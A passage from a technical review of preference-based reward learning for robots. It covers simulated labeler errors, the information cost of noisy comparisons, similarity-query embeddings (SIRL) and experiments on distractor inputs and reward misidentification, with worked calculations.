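Watching the videos also takes time. Bıyık reports in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that learning from spoken-style corrections was almost twice as fast as learning from comparisons, partly because the person watches one movement instead of two.

### Imperfect simulated labelers

A person who replaces a script will sometimes make mistakes, hesitate or refuse to choose. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built simulated labelers that do the same. Each one starts from the true reward $r_t$ at every moment of a video of length $H$ and computes a weighted total:

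$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t$$

The labeler then multiplies each total by a setting $\beta$ and chooses a video using the Bradley-Terry probabilities. A higher $\beta$ makes it pick the better video more reliably, and $\gamma$ controls how much earlier moments count. Lee and colleagues made six labelers by changing one thing at a time.

| Labeler | Change | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none ($\beta$ is infinite, $\gamma = 1$) | always picks the video with the higher total |
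| Stoc | $\beta = 1$ | picks at random, with the Bradley-Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | 10% error rate | gives the wrong answer to one query in ten |
| Skip | minimum reward | declines to answer if both videos are poor |
| Equal | minimum difference | answers "equal" if the totals are close |
| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | gives more weight to the end of the video |

The Stoc labeler makes most of its errors on close calls, where an error matters less, while the Mistake labeler is wrong 10% of the time however close the rewards are. If the rewards are 2 and 1, Stoc is wrong 27% of the time. If they are 5 and 1, it is wrong less than 2% of the time. The Myopic labeler gives a moment ten steps before the end only 35% as much weight as the last one.

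Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip labelers but often poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On the four-legged walking task, Equal and Skip even worked better than Oracle, so letting people decline to choose, which is easier for them, may also improve learning. Softening the labels during training, a common remedy for errors, didn't help.

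The robots in these tests learned from joint angles and positions instead of camera images, so the results don't directly measure how errors affect a vision encoder.

Recent robotics papers still simulate mistakes this way, often at higher rates. *TREND* (2025) reverses 20%, 30% or 40% of labels, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) alters 16% or 28%. The researchers chose these rates to test their methods and did not measure them in people.

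### How often people agree with a script

Kim and colleagues did compare human and scripted labels, in 2023, and found that disagreement was "quite high" on all their simulated tasks. In one maze example, the person chose correctly by noticing which way the robot was heading, which the script didn't take into account. The labelers were the researchers themselves, who knew the tasks well. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) also warns against treating the two kinds of labels as interchangeable, after one method did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones.

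Disagreement with a script measures human error only if the script's answers are correct. To ensure this, Kadokawa and colleagues showed five people a reference video above each pair and asked which of the two robots stood more like the one in the reference. They told the participants to consider only body height and tilt and ignore the gait. All five answered the same 105 queries and could choose "can't decide".

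When the two robots were about equally far from the reference, people couldn't decide on around 60% of queries. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difficulty. They made no errors once the difference exceeded 0.3 on the researchers' scale, roughly the gap between a robot that matches the reference and one whose body is 17 cm too high or too low. Error rates of up to 20% are therefore realistic for close comparisons, but a uniform rate of 30% or 40% would be pessimistic for a task this simple. The conditions were favorable, though, because participants could look at a reference and were told what to ignore.

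Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, also found that people struggled with many of the queries their algorithm selected, because the two movements looked identical. The researchers let people skip such queries. RAPL requires a strict order, so a person who can't tell two videos apart has to guess.

A more practical measure is how well the robot performs after training on each kind of label. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares the two on seven simulated robot datasets. The average score was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones, and the largest drop was on a walking task, from 108.1 to 90.8. On the four manipulation tasks, where four people from outside robotics did the labeling, the averages were nearly the same, at 67.6 with scripted labels and 67.2 with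 human ones. (Two of those tasks have identical scripted scores and margins, which may be a copying error.) None of the four tasks tested whether the labelers or the robot reacted to distractors.

Some human labels depend partly on the script. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) asked five volunteers to answer 400 queries about a simulated arm opening a window. The screen showed each video's total true reward as "a soft reference". That may have made the answers more consistent, but a person teaching a robot a new preference wouldn't have such a number.

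### The cost of random errors

Information theory gives a lower limit on what random errors cost. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of answers to a two-way comparison is wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with the content of the videos, each answer carries at most

$$1 + \epsilon \log_2 \epsilon + (1 - \epsilon) \log_2 (1 - \epsilon)$$

bits. The feedback budget has to grow by at least the inverse of this number to provide the same information.

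| Wrong answers | Bits per comparison | Growth in budget | Replacement for 100 perfect comparisons | Time at 7 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100 | 12 minutes |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 | 188 | 22 minutes |
| 20% | 0.28 | 3.6 | 360 | 42 minutes |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 | 842 | 98 minutes |
| 40% | 0.03 | 34 | about 3,440 | 6.7 hours |

Answers provide much less information as the error rate rises, and none when they are wrong half the time. Letting people skip close calls can therefore help, even though it leaves fewer answers. Suppose half of 100 comparisons are easy, with no errors, and half are close calls with a 30% error rate. The easy ones provide up to 50 bits and the close calls only about 6.

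The table assumes an ideal learner, and actual training algorithms can do much worse. Cao and colleagues used a standard preference-learning method to train a simulated arm to press a button. Its success rate fell from 16% when 10% of labels were wrong to 2.3% when 15% were wrong, although by the formula that increase in wrong labels should require only about a third more comparisons.

One reason is the logarithmic penalty. If the model correctly gives one video a 99% chance of being preferred, the penalty is 0.01 when the label is correct and 4.6 when it is reversed. A few wrong labels can therefore affect the network's training more than hundreds of correct ones.

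Prior knowledge reduces the damage from wrong labels. Cao and colleagues also gave the robot a simple handwritten reward, based on distances between the hand, the button and its target, and used the preference labels only to correct it. Success rose to 98.8% when 10% of the labels were wrong, and to 46% when 15% were. RAPL's pretrained features might provide some similar protection, but this is a guess, because Tian and colleagues didn't add errors to the labels.

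How much a ranking error harms the encoder depends on which videos the person swaps. Reversing the whole order does no harm if the middle video belongs halfway between the other two, because that placement fits both the correct order and its reverse. The two orders that put the middle video last do the most harm, because they train RAPL to place the best and worst videos closer together than they should be. With only 20 rankings, a few such mistakes could matter.

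### Consistent reactions to a distractor

All these calculations treat errors as random, so that they cancel out over many labels, but a person's reaction to a distractor may not. Someone might say that a block's color doesn't matter and still tend to choose videos with red blocks, perhaps because red stands out against the table and makes the movement easier to follow.

Suppose this person sees pairs of videos that are equally good, one with red blocks and one with green, and picks red 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward that best fits these choices gives red an advantage of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. After 100 comparisons, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points, so 60% is about two standard errors from an even split. After 1,000, it is more than six. More labels therefore strengthen the evidence for rewarding red. If the person chose at random, the share of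 red picks would approach 50% and red's estimated advantage would shrink toward zero.

Asking the same person again doesn't solve the problem either. If 20% of answers are wrong at random, taking the majority of three answers to each query lowers the error rate to about 10%. But if the person is consistently drawn to red, repeating the query won't remove that bias, and an algorithm that receives only the choices can't distinguish it from a real preference for red blocks.

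Labels from more people help if those people react differently. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023), five people judged the movements of simulated robot hands, and most, but not all, of their scores matched the group's. Averaging would weaken a reaction that only one of the five had, but not one they shared, such as a tendency to notice bright objects first.

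The simulated labelers can't reveal this problem, because repainting a block would not change any of their answers. All six compute their answers from the task's true reward, and the Myopic labeler's consistent bias is toward the end of the video. The simulated labeler in RAPL used only positions and distances, so RAPL's simulated budgets of 25 to 150 rankings apply to a labeler that distractors can't influence. The experiment that produced RAPL's 20 human rankings didn't test for such influence.

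A simple check would be to show people the same movement twice, with only the color changed, and require them to pick one. About 190 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 preference. At seven seconds each, they would take 22 minutes.

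## Similarity questions about arm movements

Comparisons and rankings record what a person prefers in one task. Bobu and colleagues wanted an embedding that would serve many tasks, so their method, SIRL (Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning), trains it on similarity queries. In each query, a person picks the two most similar of three movements. The robot then uses the embedding to learn each new preference from ordinary comparisons.

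SIRL's inputs are positions and angles, not images, so the network never has to find an arm or a laptop in a picture. The experiments show how many answers it took to pick out a few relevant features from a longer list of numbers, but not how many a vision encoder would need.

### Why similarity and not preference

Suppose a robot carries coffee across a table. One day its owner wants a favorite mug kept low, so that a slip won't break it. Another day steam from a hot meal interferes with the robot's sensors, so the owner wants the mug kept high. The preferences are opposite, but both depend on height. If the owner sees two low movements and a high one, the two low ones are the most alike on either day.

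A preference can also leave out features that matter in other tasks. If the owner doesn't care about the laptop today, today's comparisons don't train the network to keep the distance to the laptop, which may matter in tomorrow's task. An embedding trained on rankings for one task, like RAPL's, can discard everything irrelevant to that task, while SIRL's should discard only what is irrelevant to every task the person might have in mind.

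Bobu and colleagues ask people to compare three movements, rather than whether two are similar, because people judge relative similarity better than absolute similarity. The answers don't show which movement is better, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes similarity queries as feedback that improves a representation but does not directly teach a reward. The total human input SIRL needs is therefore the similarity queries plus the comparisons for each task.

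### The triplet loss

If a person says that movements $A$ and $B$ are alike and $C$ is the odd one out, SIRL's penalty is

$$\max\big(d(A,B) - d(A,C) + \alpha,\ 0\big) + \max\big(d(A,B) - d(B,C) + \alpha,\ 0\big)$$

Here $d$ is the squared distance between two embeddings and $\alpha$ is a margin. The penalty is zero when the squared distances from $C$ to $A$ and from $C$ to $B$ both exceed the squared distance between $A$ and $B$ by at least $\alpha$. The penalty has two terms, one with $A$ as the anchor and one with $B$, because neither is the better movement.

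Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first depends on the hand's height, which matters, and the second on the elbow's position, which doesn't. The embeddings are (0, 0) for $A$, (0, 2) for $B$ and (1, 0) for $C$, so $B$ differs from $A$ only in elbow position and $C$ differs from $A$ only in hand height. The squared distances are 4 between $A$ and $B$, 1 between $A$ and $C$, and 5 between $B$ and $C$. With a margin of 1, the penalty is (4 − 1 + 1) + (4 − 5 + 1) = 4.

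Training weakens the embedding's response to the elbow and strengthens its response to height. Once $B$ is at (0, 1) and $C$ at (1.5, 0), the squared distances are 1, 2.25 and 3.25, and both terms are zero. This query then has no further effect, although the embedding still responds to the elbow half as strongly as before. So a penalty of zero doesn't mean the embedding ignores the elbow. RAPL's logarithmic penalty never quite reaches zero.

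### A grid world and a simulated arm

Bobu and colleagues tested SIRL on a small grid world and on a simulated Jaco arm with seven joints. Four features mattered in each.

| | Grid world | Simulated arm |
|---|---|---|
| Input numbers | 19 | 2,037 |
| Content of the input | position at nine steps, one final angle | positions and rotations of joints and objects at 21 steps |
| Features that matter | distances to three objects, size of the angle | height above the table, tilt of the hand, distances to a laptop and a person |
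| Trained weights | about 20,000 | about 3.1 million |

A simulated labeler computed the four features for three random movements and picked the two that were closest, so it never made a mistake. The number of similarity queries ranged from 100 to 1,000. To test an embedding, the researchers trained rewards on top of it for 20 new preferences, using 10 to 190 comparisons for each, and measured how often those rewards correctly predicted the answers to further comparisons. They also measured how well a linear layer could recover the four features from the embedding.

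In the grid, 100 similarity queries produced about the same accuracy as 1,000. On the arm, a network trained from scratch on 100 queries was no more useful than an untrained one. When the researchers first trained the network to compress and reconstruct its input, which takes no human labels, adding 100 queries barely changed its performance. SIRL began to outperform the alternatives on the arm with more queries, and with 1,000 it outperformed them in both settings.

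This is expected if the number of queries grows with irrelevant input, because the arm has 107 times as many input numbers as the grid but the same number of relevant features. However, the tasks also differ in the features themselves, the size of the network and the variety of movements, so the experiment doesn't isolate irrelevant input as the cause.

The variety of movements may matter a great deal. A nine-cell path between opposite corners of a five-by-five grid can only move toward the goal, so there are just 70 paths from a given corner. With seven possible angles, that makes 490 movements. One hundred random queries would include about 225 of them, or 46%, and 1,000 would include nearly all. The arm's movements came from 10,000 random pairs of start and goal positions, with random bends added, so 100 queries covered only a tiny part of what the arm could do. The grid results may therefore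 reflect how many queries it takes to cover a short list of movements more than how many it takes to learn to ignore irrelevant inputs.

The figure of 2,037 also overstates how much there was to ignore. Seven joint angles determine the position and rotation of every part of the arm, so most of the numbers at each step repeat the same information. Over 21 steps, 147 numbers are enough to describe the arm's movement, and fewer would do because the movement is smooth.

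We also cannot calculate a growth rate, because the smallest number of queries tried was 100 and the grid might have needed only 20. A cleaner experiment would keep the task, movements and relevant features fixed and add irrelevant numbers to the input.

The grid contained one distractor that would have allowed a direct test of exclusion, which was the direction of the cup's tilt. Only the size of the angle matters, so a cup tilted 30° to the left counts the same as one tilted 30° to the right. Bobu and colleagues could have reversed the tilt and measured how much the embedding changed. The linear test is weaker evidence of exclusion, but it does limit what else the embedding can represent. The embedding has only six numbers, so if a linear layer can recover four independent features from it, at most two directions are left for anything else.

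### When no training beats preference training

The researchers also pretrained networks on preference comparisons from one, ten or 50 simulated people with different rewards, using as many comparisons as SIRL had similarity queries. Another baseline was a random embedding, which is an untrained network. To the researchers' surprise, it often did better than the networks pretrained on preferences.

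Bobu and colleagues suggest that preference training picks up features that correlate with the answers but don't cause them. Starting with the wrong features can be worse than starting with a random embedding. The random embedding could also change during training on the later comparisons. Every method except SIRL worked better when those comparisons could change the whole network, so the researchers froze only SIRL's embedding.

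Another likely reason is that a reward is a single number. A movement that is good on height and bad on distance to the laptop can have the same total reward as one that is bad on height and good on distance, and a network can fit one person's comparisons without distinguishing the two. Using more people helps with this but leaves fewer answers per person. With a budget of 1,000 answers, ten people give 100 each and 50 people give 20 each. In the grid, the network trained on 50 people predicted the relevant features even worse than the random network.

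This is consistent with RAPL's success with 150 rankings, because RAPL used its encoder for the same preference that the rankings expressed, while SIRL's tests used new preferences. Discarding information irrelevant to a task is an advantage if the robot has only that task to learn.

### Ten people and 1,000 answers

For the user study, Bobu and colleagues recruited ten people aged 20 to 28 on campus, most with a technical background. They used the simulated arm but reduced the relevant features to two, height above the table and distance to the laptop, and explained both to the participants. Each person answered 100 similarity questions in an interface that let them rotate the scene and replay the movements. The researchers pooled all 1,000 answers to train one embedding.

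Each participant then received a scenario, such as a smoky kitchen in which the robot should stay high above the table, and answered 100 comparisons. The study trained a reward on 70 of them and tested it on the other 30. SIRL's embedding was twice as predictive of the two features as a random embedding, and it led to more accurate rewards on average.

Accuracy improved much less than in simulation. The reported test statistics imply that the choice of embedding explains about 25% of the variation in accuracy. That share rose to about 47% when a program answered the comparisons instead of people, which suggests that errors in people's answers made the benefit look smaller. These statistics reflect differences between people and scenarios, but not how results would vary if the shared embedding were trained on a different set of 1,000 similarity queries.

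Participants reported two difficulties with the similarity queries. Some found that how alike the movements looked depended on the viewing angle, a common problem with showing three dimensions on a flat screen. Others struggled to trade off the two features. For example, one movement might pass 10 cm above the table and 10 cm from the laptop, a second 10 cm above and 50 cm away, and a third 50 cm above and 50 cm away. The second matches the first in height and the third in distance to the laptop. Someone who worries about spills may answer differently from someone who worries about breaking the mug, so similarity answers may depend on preferences.

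SIRL did slightly better for the six people whose scenarios involved both features than for the other four. Bobu and colleagues take this as a hint that the embedding had mixed the two features, though a slight difference between such small groups is weak evidence. Mixing would make it harder to exclude an irrelevant feature, such as distance to the laptop for someone who cares only about height, because the reward would have to be based on an embedding that doesn't separate the two.

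The technical sample also limits how far the results apply. People with less experience of robots or 3D software might find the queries harder.

### Pooling answers across people

The researchers also trained the embedding on nine people's similarity answers and tested it on the tenth person's comparisons. Accuracy was almost the same as when the tenth person's similarity answers were included, and better than with a random embedding (p = 0.04). A new user might therefore need to give only the comparisons. A set of 1,000 similarity answers averages 100 per person if it serves ten people, and one per person if it serves 1,000. Each person also gives 70 comparisons for an individual reward.

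However, all ten participants had heard the same explanation of the two features. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they "almost 'engineered'" how people thought about the movements. The held-out result shows that an embedding transfers between people who agree on what matters, but not that people would agree without the explanation.

*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) offers better evidence on that point. In the study, 25 people designed signals for a small wheeled robot by choosing screen videos, sounds and head movements from large collections. Nobody told them which features to care about. The researchers recorded which options people tried on the robot and which they ignored, and used these records in place of answers to similarity questions. They trained with SIRL's two-sided loss, treating two options from the same group as alike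 and one from the other group as the odd one out. The resulting embeddings helped predict the preferences of 42 new people, generally better than embeddings learned without human input, but for head movements a random embedding tied with the best.

Trying an option took nine seconds on average, while choosing a favorite from three took 27 seconds. At 27 seconds each, 100 similarity queries would take 45 minutes. But the labels from browsing are crude. If someone tries five options out of 100, the choice carries at most about 26 bits of information but yields 23,275 possible triplets. All but 950 of those count two ignored options as alike, although the person may have ignored them for different reasons.

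Pooling can also erase real differences between people. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), users disagreed noticeably about how a robot's distance from a person should depend on the sharpness of a utensil. The study concludes that crowdsourced preferences may be a useful start but that personalization is crucial. A feature that most people ignore may disappear from the encoder's shared embedding, and the few who care about it could then no longer teach it with comparisons alone.

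### Similarity judgments since SIRL

Robotics has also used similarity judgments for other purposes. *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors* (2023) models, from images, how similar people perceive robot swarms' behaviors to be. Some research on representations now uses other kinds of feedback. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) follows RAPL and trains on preference rankings. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses spoken-style corrections to add, broaden or remove features.

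*Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used similarity judgments to measure variety. Its algorithm searches for a collection of good but different solutions, so it needs a measure of which differences count. For a flat arm with ten joints, the algorithm learned from 1,000 simulated judgments to compress 20 input numbers to two. The search then scored 72.5 out of 100, close to the 74.8 it reached with the true measure of variety and well above the 53.0 of the best method without labels.

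The robot maze experiment used only 200 judgments, although the input was about 500 numbers and only the two that gave the robot's final position mattered. This seems to be only weak evidence that the number of judgments needed doesn't grow with the amount of irrelevant input. The judgments may have contributed little, because the score of 42.0 was barely above the 40.0 that a method without labels achieved.

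The arm experiment also suggests a way to tell when there are enough answers. As Ding and colleagues varied the number of judgments, the search did better when the learned measure predicted held-out judgments more accurately. Someone training a robot could set aside some answers and keep asking for more until the measure's accuracy on the held-out set stopped rising. This would not reveal a distractor that never varied in the queries, because it would not vary in the held-out set either.

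The later work closest to the vision encoder case is Garcia and Isik's (2025) *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, which used videos of social interactions, not robots. Garcia and Isik showed people three short clips at a time and asked for the odd one out. They collected 49,484 judgments from 245 people and used 24,096 of them to fine-tune pretrained video encoders. One encoder's agreement with people on new clips rose from 64% to 71%, and its attention spread from a single spot in each frame to faces, gaze and interacting bodies.

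That is 24 times SIRL's largest budget, but Garcia and Isik wanted to cover every pair of 250 clips, which takes at least 10,375 queries, and did not look for the smallest number that would work. They also told participants to "focus on what the people are doing". Without such an instruction, people might well group clips by background. Similarly, if two robot videos show red blocks and one shows green, a person may call the red ones alike even when color doesn't matter for any task, and that answer would train the encoder to keep color.

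## Irrelevant inputs added to the robot's state

SIRL's two settings differed in too many ways to show whether irrelevant inputs increase the number of queries a robot needs. Two other studies test this more directly by keeping the task fixed and changing which irrelevant inputs the robot receives. In both, the robot gets a state vector (a list of numbers such as joint angles and positions), and a program answers the comparisons.

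### Accurate predictions and a spinning arm

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) examines how misleading correlations in the training data affect rewards learned from comparisons. In the Reacher task, a simulated arm with two joints has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food to a person's mouth on a spoon, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The researchers listed the inputs that the true reward depends on, which for Reacher are the offset between fingertip and target and the motors' effort. The joint angles, their speeds and the target's position are distractors.

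The researchers produced movements of varying quality by making a robot trained on the true reward act at random some of the time. They compared every movement with every other, so 40 movements gave 780 comparisons, 120 gave 7,140 and 324 gave 52,326. In each comparison, the program labeled the movement with the higher true reward as the preferred one. The researchers trained a network on these labels to learn a reward, then used that reward to train a new robot with reinforcement learning.

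| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant inputs | 5 | 19 | 19 |
| Distractors | 8 | 21 | 23 |
| Success, 780 comparisons | 4% | 6% | 0% |
| Success, 7,140 comparisons | 5% | 44% | 0.3% |
| Success, 52,326 comparisons | 10% | 60% | 1.3% |
| Success, true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Correct predictions, 52,326 comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |

The last row comes from 1,770 comparisons of movements that the network had not seen. In Reacher, these predictions improved slightly with more data, but the robot's average score under the true reward fell from −13.3 with 780 comparisons to −42.7 with 52,326. The arm had learned to fold up and spin very fast. This behavior scored 45.0 under the learned reward, while reaching properly scored only 3.4.

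A small error in a learned reward can pass held-out tests and still mislead reinforcement learning. Suppose the reward is the negative distance to the target in meters, plus 0.01 times the arm's speed in radians per second. If speeds in the recorded movements differ by at most 5, the speed term changes the difference between two rewards by at most 0.05, so it can reverse a comparison only when the two distances are within 5 cm of each other. The reward will therefore predict nearly all comparisons correctly. But an arm that stops on the target scores 0, while one that spins at 50 radians per second 30 cm away scores −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2. Reinforcement learning searches for the highest score, so it finds speeds that never occurred in the recordings. The held-out comparisons can't reveal the problem, because they come from the same kind of movements as the training data.

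In Reacher, faster movements had slightly higher true rewards in the training data, and the network mistakenly gave speed a small positive weight.

The largest dataset also contains less information than its size suggests. All 52,326 labels can be derived from a ranking of 324 movements, which contains at most log₂ 324!, or about 2,240 bits. A ranking of 40 movements contains about 159 bits. Increasing the number of movements eightfold, from 40 to 324, therefore increased the number of comparisons 67-fold but the information at most 14-fold. At seven seconds per answer, a person would need about 102 hours to label the largest set, and none of its movements show the arm spinning.

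Tien and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to fix this by showing the labeler the robot's mistakes. In each of 50 rounds, they recorded ten movements by the latest version of the robot, compared them with one another and with earlier recordings, and continued training. The robots still performed poorly, even though the rewards still predicted preferences well.

### Taking the distractors away

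The researchers kept the number of comparisons at 7,140 and removed Reacher's distractors a few at a time. Performance improved almost linearly, and was drastically better once all the distractors were gone. This is direct evidence that irrelevant inputs can hurt performance when the number of comparisons is fixed. It doesn't show how many more comparisons would have made up for each distractor, and the results with 52,326 comparisons suggest that more of the same kind wouldn't have been enough.

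Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, where the main error involved a relevant input. Almost all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a smaller signed distance instead of a distance near zero. The robot then moved the spoon past the mouth and even behind the person's head. In Itch Scratching, the robot failed even with more data and no distractors. It improved only when the researchers added an input for whether a scratch had occurred. Failures that look like distraction can therefore come from movements missing from the data or a relevant feature that is hard to learn.

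Labeling errors made distractors more harmful. In Feeding, the two together greatly reduced performance. In another test, where the simulated labeler reversed fewer than 3% of the answers, performance seemed to get worse as the researchers added more labels of the same quality.

### Pruning and regrowing connections

Reacher's distractors describe the robot and its target. In *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2025) instead added numbers unrelated to the task, each drawn anew at every time step from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The robot had no indication of which inputs were real.

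R2N (Robust-to-Noise) changes the first layer of the reward network, where every input normally connects to every unit. Before training, it removes 80% of these connections at random. After every 100 training updates, it removes the fifth of the remaining connections whose weights are closest to zero, then adds the same number where new connections would reduce the prediction error fastest. R2N also prunes and regrows the first layers of the networks that control the robot.

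In the running task with 90% noise, the reward network has 171 state inputs, 17 of them real, and six motor inputs. Each input can connect to up to 128 units, which makes 22,656 possible connections. R2N keeps about 4,530 of them and replaces about 900 at a time.

R2N uses the gradient of the penalty to decide where to add connections. For a connection from input $i$ to unit $j$, the gradient is roughly the average of $x_i g_j$ over the training examples, where $x_i$ is the input's value and $g_j$ is the error signal at the unit. If $x_i$ is random noise, the products are positive about as often as negative, so their average is close to zero. If $x_i$ helps explain the preferences, it tends to rise and fall with the error signal, so the average is larger.

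During training, the real inputs gained many more connections on average than the noise inputs, but R2N can't disconnect the noise entirely in this task. Even if the 23 real inputs, including the motors, kept all their possible connections, they would use only 2,944 of the 4,530. More than a third would still go to noise inputs, and the network would have to keep those weights small.

### Five tasks with mostly random inputs

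Muslimani and colleagues added R2N to PEBBLE, a widely used method that alternates between learning a reward from comparisons and training the robot on it. The simulated teacher compared 50-step segments using the true reward. The table shows average scores over 14 runs, out of a maximum of 1,000.

| Task | Inputs | Noise | Comparisons | PEBBLE | With R2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 51 | 90% | 400 | 660 | 717 |
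| Walker-walk | 241 | 90% | 4,000 | 341 | 455 |
| Cheetah-run | 171 | 90% | 1,000 | 238 | 405 |
| Quadruped-walk | 260 | 70% | 4,000 | 185 | 309 |
| Humanoid-stand | 224 | 70% | 10,000 | 6 | 128 |

R2N also improved two other preference-learning methods on all five tasks. The relative gains were largest where the original method failed almost completely. On Humanoid-stand, R2N scored about 20 times as high as PEBBLE but reached only 13% of the maximum.

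Much of the benefit doesn't depend on finding the right inputs. The researchers also tested networks pruned once at random and never changed. On Cheetah-run, over five runs, the ordinary PEBBLE networks scored 238, the randomly pruned ones 377 and R2N 385. R2N learned faster than random pruning on this task, and it scored higher on Humanoid-stand, with 155 against 81. On the other three tasks, the differences between R2N and random pruning could easily be due to chance.

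Another test on Cheetah-run applied R2N separately to the reward network and to the networks that control the robot. Using R2N for the reward alone gave a score of 265, which is within chance variation of PEBBLE's 238. Using it for control alone gave 327, and using it for both gave 385. Noise in the control networks' inputs therefore accounts for much of the lost performance, which better preference learning alone can't recover. In three of the five tasks, R2N also did about as well as robots trained with the same noisy inputs on the true reward, which requires no human comparisons.

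### More noise, more comparisons

On Cheetah-run, Muslimani and colleagues also raised the share of noise inputs from zero to 95% while keeping the budget at 1,000 comparisons. The numbers of noise inputs in the table are approximate and calculated from these shares.

| Noise inputs | Share of inputs | PEBBLE | With R2N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 765 | 710 |
| 4 | 20% | 737 | 757 |
| 17 | 50% | 678 | 737 |
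| 40 | 70% | 474 | 598 |
| 154 | 90% | 238 | 385 |
| 323 | 95% | 109 | 280 |

Adding 17 noise inputs to the 17 real ones lowered PEBBLE's score by only about 11%, but adding 154 lowered it by more than two thirds. R2N scored slightly lower than PEBBLE without noise, but its score fell less as noise increased.

The researchers then fixed the noise at 90% and varied the number of comparisons.

| Comparisons | Time at 7 seconds each | PEBBLE | With R2N |
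|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 minutes | 176 | 373 |
| 200 | 23 minutes | 187 | 499 |
| 400 | 47 minutes | 228 | 380 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 hours | 238 | 385 |
| 2,000 | 3.9 hours | 267 | 415 |
| 4,000 | 7.8 hours | 263 | 434 |
| 10,000 | 19 hours | 277 | 416 |

With 100 times as many comparisons, PEBBLE scored about 100 points higher, still far below the 765 it reached with 1,000 comparisons and no noise. R2N did better with 100 comparisons than PEBBLE did with 10,000, and R2N's scores show no clear upward trend as comparisons increase. No number of comparisons tested made up for the noise, so we can't calculate how many extra comparisons each noise input requires. Given the separate results for reward and control, the number of comparisons was probably not the main limit.

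### Random noise and colored objects

Random noise that is redrawn at every step is unusually easy for a reward model to ignore, partly because it averages out within each video. A training batch in R2N has 128 comparisons, each with two segments of 50 steps, or 12,800 steps. If the inputs and error signals have a typical size of 1, the average that R2N uses to choose connections has a typical size of 1/√12,800, or about 0.009, for this noise. A block's color usually stays the same throughout a video, so the batch contains only 256 independent values and the typical size is 1/√256, or about 0.063. A color unrelated to the preference can therefore look about seven times as useful by chance as the noise does.

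If color correlates with the preference, the average doesn't shrink toward zero with more data. Suppose the better video contains the red object in 90% of comparisons. A reward based only on color then predicts 90% of held-out preferences correctly, and R2N's rule would favor connections to color. Only the other 10% of comparisons distinguish color from the real goal. If red were equally likely to appear in either video, half of them would, so the correlation means that five times as many comparisons are needed to get the same number of informative ones.

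The robot also can't control random noise. If the reward mistakenly adds a small multiple of a noise input, every behavior gains the same amount on average, so reinforcement learning can't exploit the error. It can exploit errors that reward the arm's speed or the position of a red cube that the arm can push to the goal.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid tasks around such distractors. In some, the robot carries a glass of water that ripples while the robot moves and calms when it stops. In recordings where the robot goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success, but the robot can also calm the water by stopping elsewhere. In another task, most of the keys the robot should fetch are yellow during training, but at test time they can be any color. With standard preference learning,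 the learned reward favored the distractor in a fairly large share of training runs, so success varied widely between runs.

Muslimani and colleagues also tested somewhat more realistic noise by recording a trained robot and drawing each noise input from the range of values of a real input. On Cheetah-run with 4,000 comparisons, PEBBLE's score fell from 263 with ordinary noise to 94 with the more realistic noise, and R2N's fell from 434 to 220. On Walker-walk, R2N no longer outperformed PEBBLE, even with 10,000 comparisons. The noise values were realistic but still unrelated to what the robot was doing. The study didn't test distractors that move with the task, which would probably be even harder to ignore.

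### From state vectors to images

A state vector can have a separate input for each irrelevant feature, so removing that input's connections excludes the feature. In an image, color has no input of its own because the same pixels also carry shape and lighting. Pruning could disconnect a patch of wall that never matters, but it could not remove a block's red color while keeping the block's position, which does matter.

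Suppose a robot needs the number $s$ and should ignore $n$, but its two inputs are $s + n$ and $s - n$. Removing either input leaves one that still mixes $s$ and $n$. The network has to add them, which gives $2s$ and cancels $n$. RAPL's last layer has to find combinations of this kind among 512 image features.

*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni et al., 2025) tested both arrangements on simulated robots that learned from the true reward instead of preferences. When the noise had its own inputs, increasing their number from 2 to 128 reduced performance only moderately. When a random matrix mixed 32 noise inputs with the real ones, performance fell sharply as the noise got stronger. The mixing destroyed no information, since the inverse matrix would recover every real input exactly.

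They also measured exclusion more directly than most studies do. Let $d_{\text{same}}$ be the average distance between the embeddings of two observations that differ only in noise, and $d_{\text{other}}$ the average distance between those of two randomly chosen observations. Their denoising factor is

$$\text{DF} = \frac{d_{\text{other}} - d_{\text{same}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}}$$

If the distances are 1 and 4, the factor is (4 − 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6. An encoder that ignores the noise completely but still distinguishes different situations scores 1.

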